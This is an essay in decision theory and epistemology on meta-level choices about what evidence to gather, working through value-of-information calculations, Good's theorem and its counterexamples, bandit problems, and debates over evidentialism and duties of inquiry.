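# Choosing what evidence to gather: justification, regress and freedom in meta-level decisions

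## The question and the agent it is asked about

A meta-level decision is a decision about how to make another decision, such as what to find out first, what to think through, and when to stop and act. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices, handles such decisions with the same tools as any other choice. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. One worry is that choosing what to investigate needs a justification beyond the agent's existing beliefs and values. Another is that deciding how to decide never ends. Both worries also arise in the debate about free will, where some philosophers have identified human freedom with the ability to stop and examine a matter before acting.

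An ordinary case illustrates most of the problem. Ruth has a bad back and must choose between a course of drugs and an operation. She does not have to choose today, and could first order a scan, phone a specialist, or spend an hour thinking about what her doctor has already told her.

### An agent that follows its evaluation

Ruth has beliefs about what is wrong with her back, and she cares about some results more than others. Together, these determine her evaluation, which is her current ranking of her options. An evaluation-following agent is one that always takes the option ranked highest in its current evaluation.

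If Ruth is such an agent, the scan, the phone call and the hour of thought belong in her ranking alongside the drugs and the operation, because she can do any of them this afternoon. So ranking the drugs above the operation does not mean she will take the drugs. She must also choose what to find out first, if anything, and she cannot avoid this choice by ignoring it, since picking a treatment straight away is one of the options.

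According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard but contested view is that an agent's beliefs and desires or values completely determine what she chooses. People may well not be like that. The same encyclopedia's *Free Will* (2002) calls it implausible that we always choose what we most strongly desire, and most of us can remember acting against our own judgement. So an agent who always follows her evaluations is an idealisation. She is still the right agent to ask about, because if even she needs something extra in order to choose what to investigate, weakness of will cannot be the reason.

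The idealisation also assumes that some option ranks at the top. If Ruth cannot say whether six weeks off work is worse than a year of moderate pain, her evaluation may leave the two treatments unranked, and many philosophers think she can be rational without ranking them. Ties are less of a problem, because she can choose between equally good treatments by tossing a coin.

### Expected utility and updating

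The usual way to build an evaluation is to give each option an expected utility. List the possible results of the option, multiply the utility of each result (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability, and add up:

EU(option) = Σ P(result, given the option) × u(result)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.6 chance that her trouble is inflammation and a 0.4 chance that it is a damaged disc, and values the outcomes as follows:

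| | Inflammation (0.6) | Damaged disc (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 90 | 30 | 66 |
| Operation | 50 | 80 | 62 |

The drugs come out slightly ahead. The utilities are less arbitrary than they look, because an agent's attitude to gambles can determine them. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the utility of Amsterdam is set at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4.

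Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends rationally, but it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The definition of an evaluation-following agent does not depend on expected utility theory, since any rule that produces a ranking would work.

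Evidence changes the ranking by changing the probabilities. Under the standard rule, conditionalisation, an agent who becomes certain of a proposition E sets her new probability for each hypothesis H to her old probability for H given E. Suppose the scan shows disc damage in 90% of people who have it and 20% of people who do not. Ruth's prior probability that the scan will show damage is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, of which 0.36 comes from the case where her disc is damaged. If the scan does show damage, her probability for a damaged disc rises from 0.4 to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. The drugs then score 45 and the operation 72.5.

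Ruth's values have not changed, and she has never departed from her ranking. Yet if she follows her evaluation, she has the operation after seeing that scan, whereas she would have taken the drugs if she had decided an hour earlier. This is why it matters how she chooses what to look at.

Decision theory treats gathering evidence as one more option with an expected utility, so an agent should seek evidence before she decides if and only if doing so has a higher expected utility than deciding on what she has. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard 2014), a dissertation on how limited agents reason, gives an example simple enough to work out by hand. A traveller is on a platform between two trains and does not know which one goes to his appointment. The schedule is upstairs. If he goes up to read it, both trains will leave and he will certainly be late. If he guesses right, he will be on time, and if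 he guesses wrong, he will miss the appointment.

Suppose being on time is worth 10, being late 6 and missing the appointment 0. If p is the probability that his best guess is right, guessing is worth 10p and checking is worth 6. At p = 0.5 he should go upstairs to check, and at p = 0.8 he should board without checking. This calculation uses only beliefs and values he already has on the platform. The dispute is over whether such a calculation is all the justification his choice needs.

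### Object level and meta-level, inquiry and deliberation

Choosing between drugs and an operation is an object-level decision, a choice among actions in the world. Choosing whether to scan, phone, think or stop is a meta-level decision. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, separates the levels with a case about saving for retirement. In the base problem, the options are amounts of money to save this year. But the saver could first deliberate about her investments, so a fuller problem includes ways of deciding as options. She could also spend time choosing how to decide, so a still fuller problem includes ways of making that choice, and a regress might start.

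Whether an act belongs to the meta-level or the object level depends on its purpose. A scan is a physical event, but it belongs to the meta-level here because its purpose is to help decide the treatment. If Ruth ordered one only to calm a nervous husband, that would be an object-level decision.

There are two kinds of meta-level options, inquiry and deliberation, which theorists of choice have treated very differently. Inquiry gathers new evidence from the world, as the scan and the phone call do. The call counts even if the specialist only reasons from facts Ruth gave him, because she didn't already know his opinion. Deliberation works out the consequences of information the agent already has, which takes some time or effort. During her hour of thought, for example, Ruth may remember that a similar drug once made her ill. She already knew this, but it had not yet affected her ranking.

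Icard distinguishes questions to nature from questions to oneself. In his example, a driver choosing between two highways can improve on a near-random choice just by thinking about the day of the week, the likely traffic and any construction he can recall. The driver's estimates change even though he has observed nothing new.

Conditionalisation has no obvious place for this, since the driver has not learned a new fact from experience. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, admitted in a 1967 passage quoted by Icard that his postulates require people to act on the logical implications of everything they know. An agent that met this standard would gain nothing from an hour's thought. Only a bounded agent, one whose thinking is limited or uses time or other resources, has reason to plan its deliberation. Every person and every machine built so far is bounded in this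 sense.

### Cause, rationality and freedom

Suppose Ruth orders the scan, and a friend asks whether that choice needed a justification of its own. The friend might want to know what caused her to investigate this first, what made it rational, or what made it up to her. These questions have different answers in some cases, but they are easy to confuse because, for a person at her best, one story seems to answer all three: she weighed her options, judged the scan best, and so ordered it.

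Whether an action is rational is a separate question from what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the ones for which someone acts. Suppose Ruth's clinic books a scan for every new back patient and she goes along with this without thinking. The scan may be what her evaluation would have ranked first. If so, it was the rational thing to do, but her evaluation did not cause her to do it.

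Reasons can also explain an action without justifying it. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action*, describes a Galahad whose conduct we can explain completely by the reasons he took himself to have, although it rests on false beliefs and crazy desires and nothing justifies it. If Ruth had begun by consulting a man with a pendulum because she sincerely believed in his record, she would be in a similar position. Her evaluation would have caused the visit, but whether the visit was rational would depend on the standard. Decision theory in its minimal form requires only that an agent's attitudes cohere, not that her beliefs be reasonable or her desires appropriate. The visit may be rational by that standard, but it would be irrational by one that also assesses her beliefs.

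The verdict can also depend on what the agent is assumed to know. Someone entering a maze for the first time would do best to walk straight to the exit, but, as Icard points out, this advice is useless to a person who does not know the route. He therefore distinguishes three uses of decision theory: designing an agent, assessing it from outside, and guiding it while it deliberates. A first move that looks foolish when assessed from outside can be the best one available to the agent as it deliberates.

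Whether a choice was rational can also depend on the level at which it is assessed. Thorstad imagines a traveller who books the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is often a sensible way to choose, given the time and effort a full search takes. But it can lead her to turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and pay nearly $150 for a barely adequate one. Thorstad holds that each level should be assessed separately, so the traveller decided rationally how to choose and then chose irrationally. The economist Herbert Simon, whose view Thorstad opposes, counted behaviour as procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On either view, we have to say whether we are asking about the rationality of choosing that room or of the method used to find it.

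Whether such a choice is free is a separate question. According to the encyclopedia's entry on free will, philosophers who call a choice up to someone commonly mean either that she was able to choose otherwise or that she was its source. The entry describes Luke, an agoraphobic with an irresistible desire not even to choose to go outside. Suppose Luke also has Ruth's bad back, and that phoning the specialist is a better first step than travelling across town for a scan. His evaluation favours phoning, and he sensibly does so, but he could not have chosen the scan. The call was therefore not up to him if freedom requires the ability to choose otherwise. If he only has to be the source of the choice, the answer may depend on whether the call came from his weighing of the options or from his fear.

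A person can also choose freely but foolishly. Suppose Ruth falls short of the ideal agent. Nobody is pressuring her and she has no phobia, but she spends the hour thinking while someone else takes the month's last scan appointment. She knew all along that the appointment was worth more to her than the thinking. Few people on any side of the free-will debate would say that her bad judgement made the choice less hers.

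That debate is mostly about determinism, the thesis that the remote past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Libertarianism, in its non-political sense, is the view that the two are incompatible. Botham's *Libertarianism* adds that, on this view, someone does act freely. A compatibilist and a libertarian could agree about whether Ruth's scan was a good idea.

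An evaluation-following agent need not live in a deterministic world. Its evaluation fixes its choice, but chance might have affected the evaluation, for instance through which leaflet Ruth picked up in the waiting room. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a free agent must be able to choose differently with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including her evaluation. The lack of that ability need not bother someone who agrees with the Stoic Chrysippus that an action is up to you when it results from your own choice among the options as you see them, even though earlier causes determined that choice.

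The demand for a further ground also differs depending on whether the question is about causes, justification or freedom. Ruth's belief that a scan would help has causes, which have causes in turn, but she can order the scan without tracing any of them. A regress of justifications looks more troubling, because if each justification rests on another, it is unclear where the support comes from. With freedom the problem is different again. John Locke objected that asking whether a man can will what he wills supposes one will behind another without end.

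## How an agent's present beliefs and values rank what to investigate

Ruth can work out what the scan is worth before she has it, using only the beliefs and values she already holds. Recall that the drugs are worth 66 to her now, and that a scan showing disc damage, which has a probability of 0.48, would move her to the operation, worth 72.5. There is a 0.52 chance that the scan shows no damage. In that case her probability for a damaged disc would drop to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, and she would take the drugs, now worth about 85.4. So deciding after the scan is worth

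0.48 × 72.5 + 0.52 × 85.4 = 79.2

The scan raises her expected utility by 13.2. This is its value of information, the expected gain from deciding after learning a piece of evidence instead of before. If the fee, the wait and the discomfort together lower her expected utility by less than 13.2, having the scan ranks above taking the drugs straight away.

In general, let a stand for an act, s for a state of the world and e for a possible result of the inquiry. Then

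Value of deciding now = max_a Σ_s P(s) u(a, s)

Value of deciding after the result = Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_s P(s | e) u(a, s)

where max_a picks out the highest figure that any act achieves. The value of information is the second quantity minus the first. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces this definition to a 1931 article by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and thinks it a bigger contribution than the famous theorem that follows from it.

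### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in Hosiasson's article. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s on which Frank Ramsey sketched a version.

The proof is easiest to follow if we split each treatment's expected utility by what the scan would show. For example, there is a 0.12 chance that Ruth has inflammation but the scan shows damage, and a 0.36 chance that her disc is damaged and the scan shows it. The drugs therefore get 0.12 × 90 + 0.36 × 30 = 21.6 of their expected utility from cases where the scan shows damage.

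| | Scan shows damage | Scan shows no damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 21.6 | 44.4 | 66 |
| Operation | 34.8 | 27.2 | 62 |

If Ruth decides now, she has to pick one row, and the best total is 66. If she waits for the scan, she can pick a row separately in each column. She picks the operation in the first column and the drugs in the second, which gives 34.8 + 44.4 = 79.2.

The same reasoning works whatever the numbers are. Write g(a, e) for the entry in row a and column e, so that g(a, e) = Σ_s P(s and e) u(a, s). The theorem is that

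Σ_e max_a g(a, e) ≥ max_a Σ_e g(a, e)

Let a* be the act with the highest total. In each column, the highest entry is at least as high as the entry for a*, because a* is one of the acts in that column. The sum of the highest entries is therefore at least the total for a*. That sum is the value of deciding after the result, and the total for a* is the value of deciding now. This proves the theorem that the expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations.

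The inequality is strict if some result with positive probability would make a* no longer the best act. Otherwise the evidence has no value for this decision. If nothing a specialist could tell Ruth would change her mind about her treatment, consulting him has no value for that choice, even if she would learn a lot about backs.

Pettigrew points out that true information can mislead, so the theorem needs a proof. There is a 0.12 chance that Ruth has inflammation but the scan shows damage. She would then have an operation worth 50 to her when the drugs would have been worth 90, which lowers the value of the scan by 0.12 × 40 = 4.8. There is also a 0.36 chance that the scan correctly moves her from drugs worth 30 to an operation worth 80, which adds 0.36 × 50 = 18. The difference is the scan's value of 13.2 given earlier. Good proved that, by the agent's own probabilities, the helpful cases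 always make up for the misleading ones.

Hosiasson proved a more general result about choosing between inquiries. If two sources require the same resources, and one provides all the information the other does and more, then the more informative one is at least as good. In the table, extra information splits a column in two, and being able to choose separately in each half cannot reduce the total.

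### What the proof requires

The conclusion is false if stated without its assumptions, as Schwarz insists in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Most of the assumptions are easy to miss because they hold in ordinary cases like Ruth's.

The evidence has to be free. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, requires that neither running the test nor its result makes any later outcome better or worse, so the scan isn't free if Ruth would spend a week dreading the result. But this assumption is the easiest to drop, since she can subtract the dread from the scan's value along with the fee.

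Gathering evidence must also leave the world and the agent's options as they were. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, so it can't be used again.

The agent must be certain that she will respond well to what she learns, by conditionalising on it and then choosing the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner is better off without the experiment. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that agents have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, and that this uncertainty can rationally require them to turn down free and relevant information.

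The possible pieces of evidence must also be true and must not overlap, so that exactly one of them is correct in each state of the world. Ye illustrates what can go wrong otherwise with a clock that has one hand, no markings and four possible positions, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can only rule out the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, she learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so she becomes 2/3 confident that the hand is at an even number when it is at an odd one. If the hand is at an even number, she becomes 2/3 confident that it is at an odd one. Suppose she can bet on odd or on even, winning 40 cents if she is right and losing 60 if she is wrong. Without looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and declines both bets. If she looks, she bets on the wrong one and loses 60 cents every time. She should therefore not look, even though everything she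 would learn is true.

This works only if she can't tell exactly what evidence she has. If she noticed that she had ruled out position 3 and nothing else, she could infer that the hand was at 1. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be unable to tell what evidence she has. Those who think this is possible must accept that free evidence is sometimes worth refusing.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to observations that shift the agent's probabilities without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight. Skyrms dropped every assumption about what causes the change of belief, so his version covers even changes that come from thinking alone. He still requires that the agent's present probability for something be x, given that her later probability for it will be x. Ulysses does not meet this condition when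 he approaches the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he thinks they will be just as dangerous if it does. He does not regard this change of belief as learning, and he is right to have himself tied up.

Lastly, the proof uses the same probabilities for the states whichever act is being considered. Evidential decision theorists don't, because they judge an act by how good it would be to learn that they were going to do it. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. Skyrms supposes that the predictor first offers a free look inside, and is just as accurate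 about people who get this offer. The evidential decision theorist foresees that if he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees. That would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so he declines to look. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, and Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for them.

### Choosing between two tests

Most inquiries take time or money, and the agent usually has to choose among several. Suppose she has a safe option that pays 50 and a risky one that pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. She values payoffs at face value, so the risky option is worth 40 to her, and without further information she takes the safe one.

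Test X costs 15 and reveals for certain whether the risky option will pay. With probability 0.4 the test shows that it will, and she gets 100; otherwise she takes the safe 50. Her expected payoff before the cost of the test is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. So X has a value of information of 70 − 50 = 20 and a net gain of 20 − 15 = 5.

Test Y costs 2 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the risky option will pay. The probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After a positive result, the probability that the risky option will pay is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.727, so she takes it and expects 72.7. After a negative result, it is 0.08/0.56, or about 0.143, so she takes the safe option. Her expected payoff is 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 = 60. Y's value of information is only 10, but its net gain is 8, so she runs Y first.

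Once she has seen the result of Y, X is no longer worth its price of 15, although it was worth buying before she had any evidence. After a positive Y, X would raise her expected payoff from 72.7 to 0.727 × 100 + 0.273 × 50 = 86.4, a gain of 13.6. After a negative Y, X would raise it from 50 to 0.143 × 100 + 0.857 × 50 = 57.1, a gain of 7.1.

She could have worked all this out before running anything, by comparing complete plans:

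| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option now | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Run X, then choose | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| Run Y, then choose | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Run Y, and X if Y is positive | 66 | 8.6 | 57.4 |
| Run Y, and X if Y is negative | 64 | 10.4 | 53.6 |
| Run both | 70 | 17 | 53 |

Comparing whole plans is more reliable than judging each test alone. Suppose an agent has one try at opening a safe that contains 100 and has a two-digit code. She can take 50 instead of trying, and she can buy each digit of the code for 10. Knowing one digit would give her only a 1 in 10 chance of opening the safe, so she would still take the 50, and the digit would be worth nothing. Knowing both would guarantee her the 100, so together they are worth 50 and cost 20, but an agent who valued them one at a time would buy neither.

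Even when evidence is free, it matters that an agent compares whole plans. Skyrms describes an agent who can always get more free information and can always put off acting a little longer. Each time, Good's theorem seems to imply that she should wait. But if she always waits, she never acts, and so never gets the payoff that was supposed to make the information valuable. The theorem compares deciding now with deciding later, so it doesn't cover a plan of never deciding.

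The comparison can even include acts unrelated to the decision. In one of Pettigrew's examples, making a sandwich is an alternative to checking the weather before a walk.

### An agent that counts only the next payoff

This method fails if the agent considers only the immediate payoff of each act. The safe option then scores 50, the risky one 40, Test Y −2 and Test X −15. Even a free and perfect test would score 0, because running a test has no payoff in itself. The agent therefore takes the safe option at once and misses the expected gain of 8 that Test Y offered.

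The loss is larger when the choice repeats. Suppose the agent faces it ten times, and the risky option either pays 100 every time or never pays, so that one trial reveals which. If she takes the safe option throughout, she gets 500. If she tries the risky one first, she expects 40 from the trial. With probability 0.4 she then collects 100 in each of the other nine rounds, and otherwise she goes back to the safe option and collects 50 in each:

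40 + 0.4 × 900 + 0.6 × 450 = 670

Yet an agent that counts only the next payoff never tries the risky option. In round one she compares its 40 with the safe option's 50 and chooses the safe one. She learns nothing from this, so she makes the same choice in every later round. Even with only two rounds, trying the risky option first would have been better, since that plan yields 110 and choosing the safe option twice yields 100.

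She follows her evaluation perfectly and cares about money exactly as much as an agent who explores. But her evaluation leaves out nine tenths of the consequences of her first action, so it ranks inquiries badly.

### Settling on the worse option for good

An agent that looks ahead can still fail to find the better option. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a shopkeeper who does not know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. He can find out only by trying the prices, just as a gambler can discover the odds of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, only by pulling them. Rothschild proved that even if the shopkeeper follows the best possible policy, valuing future profits somewhat less than present ones, there is a positive probability that he will settle permanently on the less profitable price.

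A small change to the repeated example shows how this can happen. The safe option still pays 50 each round. The risky option is now either good, paying 100 in 80% of rounds, or a dud that never pays, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Her chance of getting 100 on the first try is still 0.4. There is no last round, but each round counts 80% as much as the one before, so all the later rounds together count 4 times as much as the present one (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4).

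She loses 10 on average in the first round by trying the risky option. There is a 0.4 chance that it pays. If it does, she will know that it is the good kind and will earn an extra 30 per round from then on, which is worth 120. Her expected gain from the trial is therefore 0.4 × 120 = 48, which exceeds the expected loss of 10, so she tries it.

Suppose it doesn't pay. Her probability that the option is the good kind falls to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. A second trial would pay 13.3 on average, 36.7 less than the safe option. Even if that trial were certain to reveal the truth, the expected gain would be only 1/6 × 120 = 20, so she returns to the safe option. Taking it teaches her nothing about the risky one, so her beliefs don't change and she never has a reason to go back. If the risky option was the good kind, there was a one in five chance that she would abandon it permanently after a single trial.

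More patient agents make this mistake less often. If each round counted 99% as much as the one before, she would give up only after three failures in a row, which happens one time in 125 when the risky option is good. At any fixed discount rate, though, she can still reach a point where she expects to lose more than she gains from another trial.

I think this shows neither that she failed to follow her evaluation nor that the evaluation was defective. Given what she believed at the start, no other policy had a higher expected payoff. She was unlucky, and bad luck could be permanent under the policy that was best for her.

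### Agents who should refuse free evidence

Good's proof works by adding up what a plan contributes under each result, so it applies only to agents who value plans by that sum. Some decision theorists deny that rational agents must value plans this way.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes. The agent values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less, and the agent tends to prefer safer options.

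*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) applies this to a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent holds one ticket and can take either a sure $1,000 or a gamble that pays nothing if she holds ticket 1, $2,000 if she holds one of tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 otherwise. If r(p) = p² and she values money at face value, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she prefers the sure $1,000.

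Now someone offers to tell her, for free, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000 and her choice makes no difference. If it is, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to her, so she will take it. Either way she ends up with what the gamble pays. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to accepting the gamble, and because she ranks the gamble below the sure $1,000, she would rather not know. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence, which the chance of helpful evidence does not always offset.

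Ye proposes a way to preserve the value of evidence. Someone with no forecast can plan to take an umbrella or to leave it at home. With a forecast, she can also plan to take it only if rain is predicted. Evidence adds plans without removing any, so it cannot hurt an agent who will stick to the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived. The ticket holder could listen to the information and keep the sure $1,000 regardless.

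But an evaluation-following agent can't keep to the plan just by resolving to. Once she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she ranks the gamble first, so by definition she takes it. She could keep to the plan only if she valued keeping to plans enough that she no longer ranked the gamble first. Otherwise, her best option by her present ranking is to refuse the information.

Imprecise probabilities cause similar trouble. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules. An agent following one such rule, Γ-maximin, calculates each option's expected value under every probability function she has not ruled out, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

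Pettigrew discusses this rule alongside Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose the agent can bet £1m on "yellow or black" or on "yellow or red". The first bet has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions are. The second might have a chance as low as 1/3, so she prefers the first. Before she chooses, she can find out whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet wins only on black, and for all she knows there are no black balls, so she switches to the second. Looking would therefore give her the same payoffs as choosing "yellow or red" at the start, which guarantees only half the chance of winning that "yellow or black" does, so she would pay not to look.

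In other cases an ordinary maximiser of expected utility should refuse, because other people will react to what she learns. Suppose a man with £100,000 has a 50% chance of an illness that would cost him £64,000, and that his utility is the square root of his wealth in thousands of pounds. Without insurance, his utility is equally likely to be 10 or 6, so his expected utility is 8. Insurance at the fair price of £32,000 leaves him with £68,000 for certain, which gives him a utility of about 8.25. He can also take a free genetic test that would tell him whether he will fall ill.

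If he could take the test in secret, he should. He would buy insurance only after a bad result, and would expect about 9.1. But if the insurer finds out that he has taken the test, it will charge him the full £64,000 without needing to see the result, because someone who has taken the test and still wants insurance must have had bad news. He then ends up with 10 or 6, just as if he had no insurance, and is worse off on average than if he had never taken the test. The proof does not cover this case, because taking the test changes the price of one of his options. He can see this in advance, so he ranks the test below buying insurance now.

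### Whether ranking inquiries takes a second set of values

The value of exploring depends on how many rounds remain, so a fixed bonus for novelty would sometimes mislead the agent who never explores. The information from a first trial is worth 20 for each round that remains after it, which comes to 180 in the ten-round case and nothing in the one-round case. A bonus of 11 for trying anything new would make her try the risky option in the first of ten rounds, but it would also make her try it when there is only one round, where she loses 10 on average and has no use for the information. The right bonus would have to vary with the value of the information, which she can calculate from the beliefs and values she already has.

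A more serious candidate for a second set of values is the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, valued for its own sake. Pettigrew presents a 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie, parallel to Good's, that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences. So an agent who cared only about accuracy would also have reason to welcome free evidence. But to choose which questions to pursue, she would still need to know how much accuracy on each one matters. Campbell-Moore and Salow observe that it is natural to think testing an ambitious scientific theory matters more than counting blades of grass. If Ruth is curious about her spine whatever the treatment, satisfying that curiosity is one of the things she values, and it adds to the worth of the scan in the same ranking that includes the drugs and the operation.

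Buchak suggested that refusing free evidence might serve an agent's goals and still be a fault in terms of accuracy. If so, the ticket holder would still be epistemically at fault. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that if it is rational to weight outcomes for risk, it is natural to weight accuracy for risk too. They show that an agent who does so will sometimes do better epistemically by avoiding evidence.

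A single evaluation sometimes fails to rank two inquiries. Suppose that, in the Test Y example, the agent can say only that the probability of the risky option paying is between 0.2 and 0.4. The net gain from Y then ranges from −2 to 8, and unless she has a further rule for handling imprecision, her evaluation does not settle whether to run it. An extra value could break the deadlock, but so could a coin toss. The deadlock comes from her imprecise beliefs rather than from inquiry in particular, since she would face the same one in choosing between the safe and risky options if the range were 0.4 to 0.6.

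The evaluation also gives no value to looking for something the agent is certain is not there. If Ruth gives a tumour zero probability, a test whose only use is to detect one is worth nothing to her, even if she has a tumour and dreads tumours most. A second set of values would not correct this, because her mistake is in her beliefs. Her evaluation can rank inquiries alongside her other options if it counts later outcomes and her probabilities are precise enough to compare her available plans. This leaves aside the effort of working out the ranking.

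## Whether choosing the evidence changes what the evidence justifies

So far, the scan has mattered because it might change Ruth's treatment, but it would also change what she is justified in believing about her back. Because she chooses whether to have it, she has some control over which beliefs she is justified in holding. She could misuse that control, for instance by looking only where she expects good news. Philosophers disagree about whether her beliefs would then be unjustified or whether she would only have made a bad practical decision.

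### Evidentialism

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) argue that justification depends only on evidence. They hold that belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement towards a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of her. Our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in existence is odd or even, so we should suspend judgement about which it is.

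Hilary Kornblith describes a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper and is so absorbed in his own success that he doesn't hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified, because it results from irresponsible behaviour. Feldman and Conee reply that this depends on what the physicist noticed. If he knows that his colleague is objecting, he has some evidence against the theory. If he noticed nothing, his evidence is the same as before the talk, so he is as justified as he was then. He may lack intellectual integrity, but that is a judgement of his character. Their thesis is about which attitudes fit a person's evidence, "however one came to possess that evidence".

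They accept that a thorough pursuit of the truth may require gathering evidence responsibly. Later, in 2000, Feldman classed questions about whether to gather more evidence as moral or prudential. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, by Flores and Woodard, quotes that passage and also Thomas Kelly's 2003 view that reasons to run an experiment are instrumental, but that once the results are in, what it is rational to believe is not an instrumental matter. This division suits an evaluation-following agent, who can follow her evaluation in choosing what to investigate and then base her beliefs on the results.

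### Epistemic duties to inquire

Hall and Johnson (1998) take the boldest opposing view. They argue that we have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about every proposition that our present evidence leaves uncertain. On their view, Ruth is failing in her duty about her back, the ducks and almost everything else. In *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, Thorstad (2022) objects with the case of a detective who goes home each evening to be with her family when she could stay and learn more. Everyone would say that she ought to go home and that doing so is rational.

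Flores and Woodard think cases like this are compatible with weaker duties to gather evidence. Such a duty might be pro tanto, meaning that it counts in favour of inquiring but other considerations can outweigh it. Or it might be imperfect, like a duty to give to charity, which leaves people free to choose when and how to fulfil it. The detective could have either kind of duty and still be right to go home.

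Flores and Woodard defend duties to gather evidence with examples of people we criticise. Claire gets all her nutrition news from one website, which recommends putting coconut oil in coffee. The advice happens to have scientific backing, but the site gives no good evidence for it. Larry, a chemistry student, looks only at the pictures in his textbook, and so believes that electrons circle the nucleus in neat tracks. He would have learned otherwise by reading the text. We would trust Claire less about nutrition and Larry less about atoms, even if their beliefs fit the evidence they have. Flores and Woodard argue that trusting someone's word less is a distinctively epistemic kind of criticism, since we don't normally do it in response to purely moral failings. If this kind of criticism is legitimate, we have reason to think that Claire and Larry are breaking epistemic norms.

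An evidentialist can reply that Larry has evidence he is missing something, because he knows the book contains text. But Flores and Woodard would also criticise someone who has spent so long in a closed circle of sources that he has no sign that others exist. The evidentialist can also reply that the fault is practical. Flores and Woodard answer that we criticise people like Claire whether or not they care about the subject, and that a person can deserve moral criticism without deserving epistemic criticism. For example, a skilled gossip may behave badly, but we rely on what he tells us about other people's lives.

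This argument is weaker than it appears. We sometimes trust a person less just because we know more than she does, and that isn't a criticism of her. Flores and Woodard therefore count a loss of trust as criticism only if it comes with a judgement that the person is blameworthy or has damaged the relationship. But their opponents deny that someone with no interest in nutrition deserves epistemic blame for not reading about it. Both sides can accept that our lower trust in Claire shows she is a poor source.

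Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues from a conflict between a norm of inquiry, which she calls "zetetic", and a norm about what we may come to know. She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. Meanwhile she could learn many things about the passers-by or work out the time in Shanghai, but doing so would ruin her count. According to her zetetic instrumental principle, if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to doing so. She is therefore not permitted to learn many of the things she easily could during that hour. Yet epistemologists ordinarily assume that we are always permitted to come to know what we are in a position to know. If both norms are epistemic, then epistemic norms both permit and forbid the same belief.

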